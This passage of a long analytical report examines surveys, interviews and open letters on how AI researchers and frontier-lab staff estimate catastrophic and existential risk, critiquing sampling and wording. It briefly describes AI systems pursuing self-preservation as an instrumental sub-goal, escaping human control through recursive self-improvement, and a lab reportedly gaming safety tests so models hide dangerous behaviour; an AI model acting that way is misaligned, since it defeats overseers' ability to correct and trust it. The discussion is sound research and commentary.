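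Each way of asking also has its own bias. Asking about extinction can make it seem more likely and can put people off answering. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the AI Impacts questions and declined to take part because many of them were written from the perspective of people who expect doom. Sceptics could answer the UCL question by complaining about hype, and about 5% of respondents did. But the question allowed only "one thing", so a danger that every respondent ranked second would have scored close to zero.

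In the UCL survey, 87% of respondents thought that the benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks, and only 9% thought the risks were greater. These answers don't rule out serious worry about AI either, because many people see both great promise and great danger in it, as the AI Impacts respondents did. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, who classed 41% of the scientists as seeing both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public.

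### Field on what researchers know about safety arguments

To find out why experts disagree so much about catastrophic risk, Field asked his 111 respondents how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

One of the safety ideas was *instrumental convergence*, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. A system meant to prove theorems and one meant to sell shoes would both fail if somebody switched them off, so both would have a reason to prevent that. Among respondents, 63% had never heard of this idea or had only heard of it, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (Field mistakenly writes in the abstract that only 21% "had heard of" it, but the 63% includes people who had.) More respondents, 47%, knew the alignment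 problem well or fairly well.

People who knew less about these ideas tended to be less worried. Field also asked about *scalable oversight*, methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than humans. Among those familiar with it, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it. This may be right, but his data only weakly support it. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The few safety researchers in the sample, who know the term from their work, could account for a good part of the correlation. It could also arise because people who are already worried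 have more reason to read about safety.

In the same survey, Field ran an experiment to test whether reading the arguments changes minds. Each respondent was randomly given one of four short texts. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a Wired article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Respondents rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but the increase was too small to distinguish from chance.

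If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, one might have expected a clearer change. But only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, or about 22 per text, so Field could have detected only a large effect. Reading a passage for less than five minutes also can't replace knowing the literature.

The wording also mattered in Field's survey. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, and 42% that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both of the first two statements. These opinions are compatible, because someone can think public debate exaggerates the danger and still want engineers to take it seriously.

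### Catastrophes short of extinction

In 2022 the NLP Community Metasurvey asked researchers in natural language processing to agree or disagree with statements about their field. About a third agreed that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war.

A person who agrees with this might put the chance at 1% or at 60%, because the statement is about what could happen. Nuclear war is also less severe than extinction. One would therefore expect more people to agree with the statement than to give extinction a substantial probability. Yet in the AI Impacts survey of the same year, at least half of respondents put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5% or more.

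Language researchers may have been more sceptical than the machine-learning researchers AI Impacts surveyed. The question format may also have made a difference, because people asked whether AI could cause a catastrophe may say yes only if they consider it a serious prospect, while people asked for a percentage may put 5% for something they consider unlikely. The language researchers also answered before ChatGPT came out, so the result is better evidence of the field's past views than of its current ones.

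A more recent study used a much lower threshold. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, in which 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries assessed 24 kinds of danger. They thought 18 were each more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe if things continue as they are. With cost-effective precautions, they put the number at five.

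Here a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm. A wave of cyberattacks could cost $100 billion without killing anyone, so these probabilities can't be compared with those for extinction, even though both are often 10%. The respondents also specialise in assessing AI risk, so they are a poor guide to what the wider field thinks. But the drop from 18 dangers to five shows how much an estimate can depend on what people assume will be done about the problem. The AI Impacts question about extinction doesn't specify whether to assume new precautions, so two people who agree about the technology may give different numbers because one has more faith in governments.

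### The Cybernews survey of October 2026

Cybernews, a cybersecurity news site, surveyed 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. The Romanian technology site Playtech reports in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* that all of them had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including preprints. About 44% were from Europe, 26% from Asia and 21% from North America.

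Several questions were about *recursive self-improvement*, where an AI system helps to build a better version of itself, which can then do the same with little human involvement. 26% of respondents thought this capability already exists, another 21% expected it within two years, and 3% said it would never come. 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would become a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% found it somewhat plausible, and 8% found it not at all plausible.

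Researchers can call a risk plausible without thinking it likely, just as most people who agree that a plane crash is a plausible way to die still board planes. A "major risk" can also be serious without ever leading to a catastrophe. This result therefore doesn't show that two-thirds of AI researchers expect a threat to humanity within five years.

In a Cybernews survey, more than four in ten respondents put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century at 10% or more, according to *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* in the French business magazine Alliancy. Asked to choose the greatest risk of the next ten years, 38% of them picked misuse by humans and 28% picked structural effects, such as power concentrating in a few companies. Misalignment, where AI systems pursue goals their designers did not intend, came third with 20%.

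At least 42 people therefore put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, but only 21 named misalignment as the greatest risk. At least half of the 42 ranked something else highest. Some of them may have expected misuse to cause the catastrophe, since Cybernews's examples of catastrophe included biological weapons. Others may have thought it was more than ten years away.

The 20% for misalignment is much higher than the 4% of UCL respondents who wrote about alignment and control. Respondents to the Cybernews survey chose from a list, which reminds people of dangers they might not have thought of and leaves less room for other worries, like hype or privacy. The survey also took place two years later, after AI systems had improved a great deal, and a few weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Because the samples were so different, it is impossible to tell how much each of these factors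 contributed.

On the pace of development, 39% of respondents wanted to slow down work on the most advanced systems and 16% wanted to suspend it temporarily, so about 55% wanted less speed than now. Another 26% preferred the current pace. Playtech's headline included only the first figure, as "almost 40%". In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% chose a slower pace. The difference may reflect a change in opinion or the wording of the questions. AI Impacts asked about AI progress in general, and people who want better medical software may still want to slow down the most advanced systems.

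Even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the true figure behind the 55% could be anywhere from a minority of researchers to nearly two-thirds. Neither Playtech nor Alliancy reports how many people Cybernews invited. If it invited thousands, the 103 who replied in the middle of a public row about AI and extinction may have been unusually keen to give their opinion. Cybernews is also a news outlet reporting on its own poll, and it gains readers from a striking result. The figures may still be right, but they can't show by themselves that researchers changed their minds between 2023 and 2026.

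## Surveys and interviews that reached staff at frontier labs

Lab employees are a small and mostly unidentifiable part of these samples of AI researchers. A 2021 poll of safety researchers, a 2024 report for the US government and a 2025 series of interviews approached them more directly. These projects were smaller, and most of the few lab employees who took part were probably already interested in the risks.

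### Safety researchers in 2021

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. His results are dated, since he ran the survey a year and a half before ChatGPT came out. But he asked staff at a frontier lab for a probability and recorded where they worked, which hardly anyone has done since.

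Bensinger wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. He also asked one contact each at OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley to pass the survey on to colleagues who studied long-term AI. Forty-four people answered, a response rate of about 38%.

In both questions, respondents estimated the chance that the future will be far less valuable than it could have been. The first question specified too little technical AI safety research as the cause, and the second specified AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 20% for the first question and 30% for the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

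These figures are probabilities of a drastic loss, which need not involve extinction. A future in which everyone is comfortable could count as such a loss if it might have been far better. One respondent, who answered 20% to both questions, was unsure whether to count such a future and tried to compromise between the two readings. Another answered 50% to the second question but said the figure would be about 15% on a narrower reading. The second question leaves out any catastrophe in which an AI system does exactly what a malicious owner wants.

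Opinions varied widely even in this small group. According to the comments in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, one person answered about 2% to both questions and another answered 98% and 96%. Bensinger had predicted in 2017 that at least 80% of safety researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and the two university centres would give more than 10% to a claim much like his first question. Of the 19 long-term AI researchers who named one of these employers, only 11 (58%) answered more than 10% to that question.

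The answers also varied by employer. MIRI staff gave much higher probabilities than the other respondents. At least five people at the Future of Humanity Institute answered the first question with about 10%. One safety researcher at OpenAI gave 25% and 30%, close to the medians for the whole group.

Bensinger showed employers as colours on a chart and gave no count for OpenAI. Of the 27 people who named an employer, five worked at MIRI, at least six at the Future of Humanity Institute and at least one at the Berkeley centre, which leaves at most 15 for OpenAI and Open Philanthropy together. Nobody named DeepMind, but another 17 people named no employer, so a DeepMind researcher may have answered.

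The survey had at most 15 respondents from OpenAI, too few to tell us much about the company, and Bensinger had asked only for people who studied long-term AI. His contact there posted the survey in a Slack channel with 85 members and told people to answer only if they fitted that description. The survey mostly excluded the engineers who trained OpenAI's models and the people who sold access to them. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded that year, was not on the list of organisations.

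Bensinger's views may also have influenced some of the 44 respondents. He notes that they may have known he thought the risk was high, and that some may have read the online debate that prompted the survey. He described the survey as a one-off, so there is no second round to show whether the same people became more worried as the technology improved.

### What lab employees told Gladstone AI

In November 2022, the US State Department commissioned a $250,000 report on the dangers of advanced AI from Gladstone AI, which GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* describes as a four-person firm. The report came out in March 2024, with a notice that it did not represent the views of the US government.

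Much of the press coverage mentioned that Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) had spoken to more than 200 people. *Defense in Depth*, the report's summary, lists officials from three governments, cloud companies, AI safety organisations, security and computing experts, and finally "formal and informal contacts at the frontier AI labs". It doesn't give the number of lab contacts. Readers of the coverage could mistake all 200 for lab employees, especially under a headline like TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*.

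The contacts included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. The authors quoted some of them without naming them or their companies. One employee said a lab was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down. Another worried that their lab could not adequately contain an AGI, although the lab believed it might build one soon. A third said that releasing a particular next-generation model for anyone to download would be "horribly bad", because it could "break democracy" if someone used its powers of persuasion to manipulate voters.

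According to the report, many technical staff also thought their labs' security could not withstand a sustained attempt by a sophisticated attacker to steal their technology. Someone with direct knowledge of one lab believed it was gaming its safety tests. A developer that knows the test questions in advance can adjust a model to pass them, but this may only teach the model to hide dangerous behaviour.

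These are mostly complaints about how companies are run. A person can think their employer's security is poor without expecting AI to end humanity. The worry about containment comes closest to a fear of AI takeover, and TIME attributes it to one person.

The project also attracted people with complaints. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, told TIME that it had become a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who were not convinced that their organisations would avoid a catastrophe. He said many of them were weighing whether to speak out publicly, even though they would probably lose their influence over later decisions if they did. Because of this selection, the report is decent evidence that some employees at these labs were alarmed in 2023, but it doesn't show how common that alarm was.

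Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes at length about AI, mostly accepted Gladstone's picture of the labs but said he had already believed something similar. In *On the Gladstone Report* he judged that the report didn't present its findings in a way that would convince an informed sceptic. Readers can't check the anonymous quotations, so how much weight they deserve depends on how far one trusts Gladstone to have chosen them fairly. Gladstone had some stake in the matter. TIME reports that the company runs technical briefings on AI for government employees, and that parts of its plan recommended that the government invest heavily in educating officials. Mark Beall, one of the report's three authors, left on the day of publication to start a political action committee on AI safety.

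### The 4% to 20% in the Gladstone report

Gladstone also asked some of its contacts for a numerical estimate. Press reports say the answers ranged from 4% to 20%, and these appear to be p(doom) figures from inside the labs.

According to Egan's CNN story, *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, the experts estimated how likely it was that something would go wrong with AI during 2024 and have "global and irreversible effects". Their answers therefore covered only one year, and such effects could include events far less serious than extinction, such as the permanent spread of a dangerous piece of software.

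Mowshowitz pointed out that 4% to 20% would make no sense as the existential risk for 2024 alone. If the risk stayed at 20% a year, the chance of catastrophe within ten years would be 89%, and even at 4% a year it would be 34%. He found the range more reasonable for a lesser catastrophe, such as one with more than a thousand deaths or $200 billion in damage, and said his own estimate would be at the low end.

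Some retellings omit the time limit. *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (Krietzberg, 2024) gives the same two percentages as the odds of AI leading to such effects, without mentioning the year. A reader would naturally take this to mean "ever" and compare the percentages with the AI Impacts medians of 5% and 10%, but the two sets of figures cover different outcomes and different periods.

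Krietzberg reports that, after publication, Harris wrote on X that the team had asked only "5-10" people. Harris added that the 20% was "slightly more anomalous", but that people working on the most advanced systems had given higher numbers in every case. If that pattern held across a lab, it would mean that those with the best view of the technology were the most worried. Among five to ten people, though, it may describe only two or three. The report itself describes the estimates as informal and probably subject to significant bias.

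No such catastrophe is known to have happened in 2024. This doesn't refute the estimates, because even the person who said 20% thought there was an 80% chance that the year would pass without one.

### Interviews with lab scientists in 2025

Severin Field, who had earlier surveyed 111 people about safety arguments, interviewed researchers in August and September 2025 about the more specific danger of AI systems that can do AI research. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports what 25 of them said.

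The interviewers defined an *intelligence explosion*, the extreme case of recursive self-improvement, as AI developing more advanced AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people. This is a central scenario for people worried about losing control of AI, because humans might have very little time to notice and correct a problem.

Seven of the 25 were research scientists working at frontier labs, and another four had worked at one before. Nine were academics, from doctoral students to professors. The remaining five came from elsewhere in industry or nonprofits. The participants included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. Field and colleagues also counted xAI as a frontier lab, but didn't list it among the participants' affiliations. To protect anonymity, they did not say how many people came from each lab.

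Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Participants could skip questions and check their quotations before publication, which may have made lab employees more willing to talk.

20 of the 25 participants identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The reasons varied:

| Concern | Interviews in which it came up |
|---|---|
| Automated research would make other AI risks worse | 18 |
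| AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it | 17 |
| Whoever got there first could gain lasting power over everyone else | 6 |
| People would lose their jobs or their relevance | 6 |
| Commercial pressure would override safety | 3 |

The first of these helps explain why so many participants ranked the risk highly. Someone who fears AI-designed viruses and someone who fears a rogue AI system can both think that faster AI research would increase the danger they fear. Participants who agreed that automated research is dangerous may therefore have disagreed about what would go wrong. One former lab employee feared that the first group to automate AI research would gain permanent control of the technology. Such a takeover by AI's owners could happen even if the AI did everything it was told.

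Field and colleagues asked participants whether they saw any risks in automated AI research and how worried they were about them compared with other AI risks. They didn't ask how likely a catastrophe was, so the 2025 interviews don't give a p(doom) for lab scientists. A person who puts the total danger from AI at 1% could still say that most of it comes from automated research. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an earlier set of interviews with AI safety experts, included a question about the probability of an existential catastrophe.

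### How lab scientists and academics differed

The two groups differed most clearly on the path to automated research. Most of the lab scientists thought steady improvements to existing methods would be enough, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. One doctoral student doubted that language models could come up with the rare ideas that change a field, since even experts can't reliably recognise these in advance.

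Lab scientists and academics also differed in how freely they felt able to discuss AI improving itself. All seven lab scientists said they regularly talked about it with colleagues, and some said their leaders encouraged this. One reported that even people at the labs who did not believe in AGI joined in. Academics described a more sceptical culture, in which raising the subject could make a researcher look like "a bit of a crackpot".

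Participants offered several explanations for the gap. A former lab employee said that people inside the labs had seen earlier predictions of a slowdown fail and had learned from that. Others mentioned that strong believers in the technology tend to leave universities for the labs. The more sceptical participants thought that companies dependent on investors have a reason to exaggerate what their systems will do.

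Outsiders should move towards the lab staff's view if the staff have better evidence, but they have much less reason to do so if believers simply choose to work at labs. Interviews held at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations. A researcher could follow the same people before and after they join a lab to see whether their opinions change.

Views at the labs and in academia overlapped more than a phrase like "lab–academia divide" suggests. Twenty of the 25 participants named automated research as one of the most serious risks, so at least four of the nine academics must have done so. Not everyone at the labs expected an explosion. One lab scientist saw the change as gradual and already under way. Another thought that systems might reach a feared level of capability and that it would turn out to be "not that big of a deal".

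Participants also disagreed about *red lines*, limits that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments if an AI system crossed them. One lab scientist said that verifying compliance would be a nightmare, and another worried that fixed limits would block useful progress. Several of those who disliked red lines preferred rules requiring companies to report what their systems can do. So a lab employee may think automated AI research is very dangerous and still oppose a rule against it.

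### How far the interviews can be trusted

Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 14% agreed to take part. They found seven participants through published papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and eight through conference workshops. The other ten came through recommendations and the professional network of MATS, an AI safety training programme. All three routes were more likely to reach people who had already thought about the subject. The team tried to correct for this by asking participants to suggest people who would disagree with them, and by deliberately including contrarians. This helps show the range of opinion but makes the proportions less meaningful, because the interviewers partly decided how many sceptics there would be.

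The seven lab scientists were not picked at random, and seven would be too few even for a random sample. If a third of all researchers at frontier labs never discussed self-improving AI with colleagues, the chance that seven people picked at random would all be among those who did would be (2/3)⁷, or about 6%. Unanimity in such a sample would therefore make a large minority unlikely but wouldn't rule it out.

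The published counts are also less exact than they look. Field and colleagues write in their abstract that 17 of the 25 participants expected companies to keep the most capable research systems for internal use or for governments, but in the results they report that half of the 20 who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep such models internal. They also list power concentration among the most frequent concerns, although it came up in only six interviews.

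How the team sorted the answers may explain some of this. Field developed the categories alone, so nobody measured whether a second reader would have agreed. For the figures comparing groups, the team used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to classify each participant's position from the transcript. This was a slightly awkward choice because Anthropic is one of the companies under study, but there is no sign that it distorted the results.

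Participants generally said that their colleagues held similar views, and Field et al. suggest that the interviews may therefore reflect the institutions more broadly. This is one of the few pieces of evidence about lab employees who didn't take part. But people tend to talk most with colleagues who share their interests, and easily overestimate how many others agree with them. A safety researcher and a product engineer at the same company could hold different views and each sincerely believe that most of their colleagues agree with them.

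Every current or former lab employee in the study was a research scientist, so the interviews leave out most of a lab's workforce, including product engineers, security teams, lawyers, sales staff and managers in other roles. The study also has little evidence about Chinese companies. A professor in China told the interviewers that firms there think mainly about applications and making money, but that was an outsider's impression.

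### A poll of AI safety leaders in 2026

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security asked prospective attendees for their estimates. The summit is an invitation-only meeting for people prominent in work on existential risk. Fifty-nine respondents agreed to have their answers published.

The median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people said 70% or more. The fourth wave of the AI Impacts survey, sent out in December 2024, had a median of 10% on a similar question with no time limit.

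Most of this difference is probably due to who was invited. The lowest answer at the summit was 5%, whereas a quarter of the AI Impacts respondents had said 1% or less. People who think the danger is negligible are unlikely to be invited to such a meeting. The organisers acknowledged that their sample leaned towards people who already thought the risk deserved their attention. A critic complained that the invitations favoured one cluster of opinion even within AI safety, and that some attendees had read influential memos before answering. One of the organisers thought the memos had less effect than the critic suggested, because many people had probably answered before reading them.

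Even this group worried about more than extinction. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another said they would not count, in their answer, a future in which humans deliberately empowered a successor species that kept many of our values. A respondent with that view could give a low answer while expecting humans to hand control to AI deliberately. Joel, the imaginary engineer who would welcome capable successors, might do the same. The poll had no question about whether respondents would approve of a handover.

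The organisers also asked whether people working on existential risk should spend more or less effort on various dangers. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more effort on the danger that a group of people uses AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Respondents leaned slightly towards less effort on takeover by misaligned AI. They may still have feared it, because the question was about where extra effort would help most, and someone can think a danger is grave but already gets its fair share.

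We can learn little about lab employees in particular from the poll, because the published results don't give respondents' employers. Some respondents may well have been on the labs' safety teams, but the label "AI safety leaders" also covers people at nonprofits, universities and funders. It would be a mistake to quote the 25% as the opinion of "people inside AI companies". It would also be a mistake to treat the difference between it and Bensinger's medians of 20% and 30% as a trend, because the two polls had different respondents and questions.

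### The missing survey of lab employees

Nobody appears to have published a later survey of frontier lab staff on existential risk, although Palisade Research has interviewed people from the labs. If any lab has polled its own employees on the subject, it doesn't seem to have released the results.

Without such a survey, journalists use the closest figures available. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) covered the fears of lab employees and compared an estimate from Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, with the 10% median for loss of control in the 2022 AI Impacts survey. The two figures were close, but the survey was four years old, it covered machine-learning researchers in general, and only 162 people had answered that version of the question. The comparison shows that Hubinger's estimate would not have been unusual among AI researchers in 2022, but not whether it is typical of his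 colleagues.

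## Open letters signed by lab employees

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies released a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). No survey or interview series has reached nearly as many lab employees. But we learn less from a signature than from a survey answer, because signers can only accept the text as it stands, and nobody records the opinions of people who don't sign.

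### What the signers agreed to

People who sign the statement agree that AI could make the future much better, but may not. They also think companies may be close to automating AI research, which creates "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They think society may need the option to buy time, and that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

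The signers don't specify which tools they mean. The tools might include a way for a lab to check that its rivals have stopped a training run, and an agreement on who decides when to slow down. Lauren Deason, who works on evaluations at Meta, signed but commented that the idea needs much more clarity.

The signers did not ask anyone to slow down now, so the headline of ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) goes further than their letter. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that many of the signers he had talked to don't want a pause but do want it to be possible to slow down later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

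The statement also doesn't mention extinction or human disempowerment. Losing control of AI systems could lead to either, but it could also mean an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed the week before. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, argues that this vagueness was deliberate and wise because it let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. Nate Soares of MIRI, whom he quotes, is less happy with it because he suspects that readers will take "emerging risks" to mean today's misbehaving models, while the signers mean machines that could wipe out humanity.

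Some signers mean that, but others don't. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the list of signers, includes public comments from 70 of them. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called building machines smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Her colleague Francesca Surraco listed risks to safety, labour markets, democratic institutions and the environment. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thinks good outcomes are the most likely but that the risk of catastrophe is high enough to take seriously.

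The signers also disagree about slowing down. David Clyde, who works on training OpenAI's models, fears every path he can see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thinks a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wants the United States to keep its lead.

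A signature on the letter doesn't show how worried the signer is. Jacob Coxon signed six weeks before he resigned from Anthropic in alarm. Jeremy Hadfield, another Anthropic employee, also signed, but commented that he doesn't believe the current pace is dangerous yet.

A signature therefore doesn't tell us the signer's p(doom), and someone who refuses to sign could be very worried but find the request too weak. Signing also doesn't show whether a person would mind AI replacing humanity, since Joel, the imaginary successionist, could sign too.

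### Who signed

The statement had 1,134 signers on the day it was published, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). Two days later it had 1,273, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison (2026) recorded 1,324 on 2 August, and Fortune still reported "more than 1,300" on 9 September. Most signers had therefore joined by the day of publication.

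Of the 1,134 people on the launch-day list, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The other 18 worked at smaller AI companies such as Thinking Machines, large ones such as Microsoft and Amazon, and a nonprofit. Mowshowitz noticed that Elon Musk's xAI was missing, although Le360 listed it among the signers' employers two days later.

Nobody appears to have published a breakdown by role. Signers described their own jobs, and many gave only the name of their company. The list includes the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and five of Anthropic's founders, among them its chief executive, Dario Amodei. "Member of Technical Staff" is a very common title, but the 1,134 signers also include recruiters, account executives, a lawyer and a content producer, so not all of them are AI researchers.

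Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Nearly a quarter of the signers (267) are anonymous to the public, so readers can't look them up and have to trust the organisers. Le360 calls the signatories "verified", but there seems to be no public account of how the organisers checked where people worked.

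### Signers as a share of lab staff

On the evening of 28 July, Andrew Trask divided the number of signers at three companies by the number of people LinkedIn showed as working there. Mowshowitz reproduces the results:

| Company | Staff according to LinkedIn | Signers | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google / DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |
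| Total | 26,259 | 1,095 | 4.2% |

Trask counted signers by searching the website for each company's name, which could also have picked up mentions in the comments. His numbers are slightly higher than those in akrolsmir's copy from the same day, but using the lower ones would only reduce the total from 4.2% to 4.0%. Later signatures also make little difference, since the total would have been 5% even if all 1,324 people on the August list had worked at these three companies.

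The headcounts are less certain. LinkedIn relies on what people write in their profiles, so its counts can include former employees and miss people without profiles. The denominator in the Google row also seems to cover only Google DeepMind, but some signers work in other parts of Google, including its cloud business. Google as a whole employs well over 100,000 people, and 199 of them would be less than 0.2%.

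The share among technical staff would be more useful, but none of the three companies seems to publish how many technical staff it employs. To illustrate how much the share depends on that number, suppose that half of Anthropic's staff and 80% of its signers are technical. Then about 437 of 2,784 technical employees signed, or 16%. If only a third of the staff are technical, the share rises to 24%. The same assumptions give 5% and 8% for OpenAI. These are not estimates, since both the 80% and the staff shares are made up.

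The share who signed was certainly much higher among senior people. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on them, and that far more than 4% of the biggest names signed.

These percentages are lower bounds on the share of staff who agreed with the text. People who signed presumably agreed with it, at least enough to accept the parts they disliked, but others may have agreed without signing. Anthropic's 9.8% could mean that 20% of its staff agreed and about half of them signed, or that 98% agreed and one in ten of them signed.

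This also makes it risky to conclude that Anthropic's staff are three times as worried as OpenAI's. The same gap would appear if half the staff at each company agreed with the text, but one in five of those who agreed signed at Anthropic and one in fifteen at OpenAI. More active organisers at Anthropic could have caused that difference.

The lower bound could be too high if many people signed without agreeing, for example to please a manager. The comments show little sign of that, although some signers had reservations. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his own signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement", because he distrusts what governments might do with such powerful technology.

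### Three earlier letters

In May 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did many of their researchers. Two months earlier, another open letter had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company who supported it, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*.

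So company leaders were willing to sign a text that named extinction and asked for no restrictions, but not one that asked them to stop. *Pacing the Frontier* makes a specific request but doesn't mention extinction. Each of the two successful texts left out something that would have reduced the number of signatures, so neither shows how many lab employees both fear extinction and want restrictions because of it.

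The letter of June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, was about whether employees can speak freely. Four of its thirteen signers still worked at OpenAI and two others came from Google DeepMind, although The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* describes them all as former OpenAI employees. The signers mentioned human extinction as the worst of several possible results of AI. They wanted companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns, to tolerate open criticism, and not to punish people who go public after other routes have failed.

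The letter arose from a dispute about *non-disparagement agreements*, in which a person promises not to criticise a company. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign lifelong agreements of this kind, and that people who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Some employees could not even reveal that the agreement existed. OpenAI responded that it had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and it released most former employees from the agreements. Until then, former employees may have kept quiet about the company's risks either because they had no complaints or because they could lose most of their savings by speaking.

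Six of the thirteen signers in 2024 were anonymous, compared with about a quarter in 2026. The 2024 group is tiny, but the difference suggests that signing may have become less risky. Three people who signed openly in 2024 also signed in 2026: Neel Nanda at Google, and William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who left OpenAI and now work at Anthropic.

In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of frontier labs asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to test them for severe dangers and take precautions. The signers gave biological weapons and cyberattacks on infrastructure as examples of these dangers, so this letter isn't direct evidence about extinction either. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, so their employees had to contradict their employer to sign. Newsom vetoed the bill later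 that month.

More than ten times as many people signed in 2026, but that doesn't necessarily mean concern grew tenfold. The labs had hired many more people by then, the new request was milder, and the employers supported the signers.

### Why people sign and why they don't

Most people hear about an open letter from someone they work with. Metz and Ghaffary mention in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that employees had been circulating the petition before it came out. After the attack on Hugging Face, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were already meeting to discuss what to do, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). An employee whose whole team is talking about the danger is more likely to see the letter and will find it easier to sign.

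Some people signed partly to influence their colleagues. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped the statement would create common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. Jeff Klingner of Google thinks coordination becomes possible once people at all the labs, in the US and China, see that everyone else wants to slow down too. Because these signers wanted a long list of names, they had a reason to sign even if they would have worded the statement differently.

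Fear for their careers, on the other hand, can keep employees from signing. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a much more demanding pledge, in which researchers would promise to stop working on AI capabilities for some months if enough people at every frontier lab made the same promise. The proposal also discusses what might deter them. They could lose their jobs, their income and their reputation. Those on H-1B visas, a common US work visa, would have 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job. Even giving their name to the organisers in confidence would carry some risk, because there may be no completely safe way to verify a work email address.

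Signing *Pacing the Frontier* was far less risky than walking out, but an employee on a visa might still reasonably decide that adding one more name isn't worth even a small chance of trouble. Such employees would be missing from the list however worried they were.

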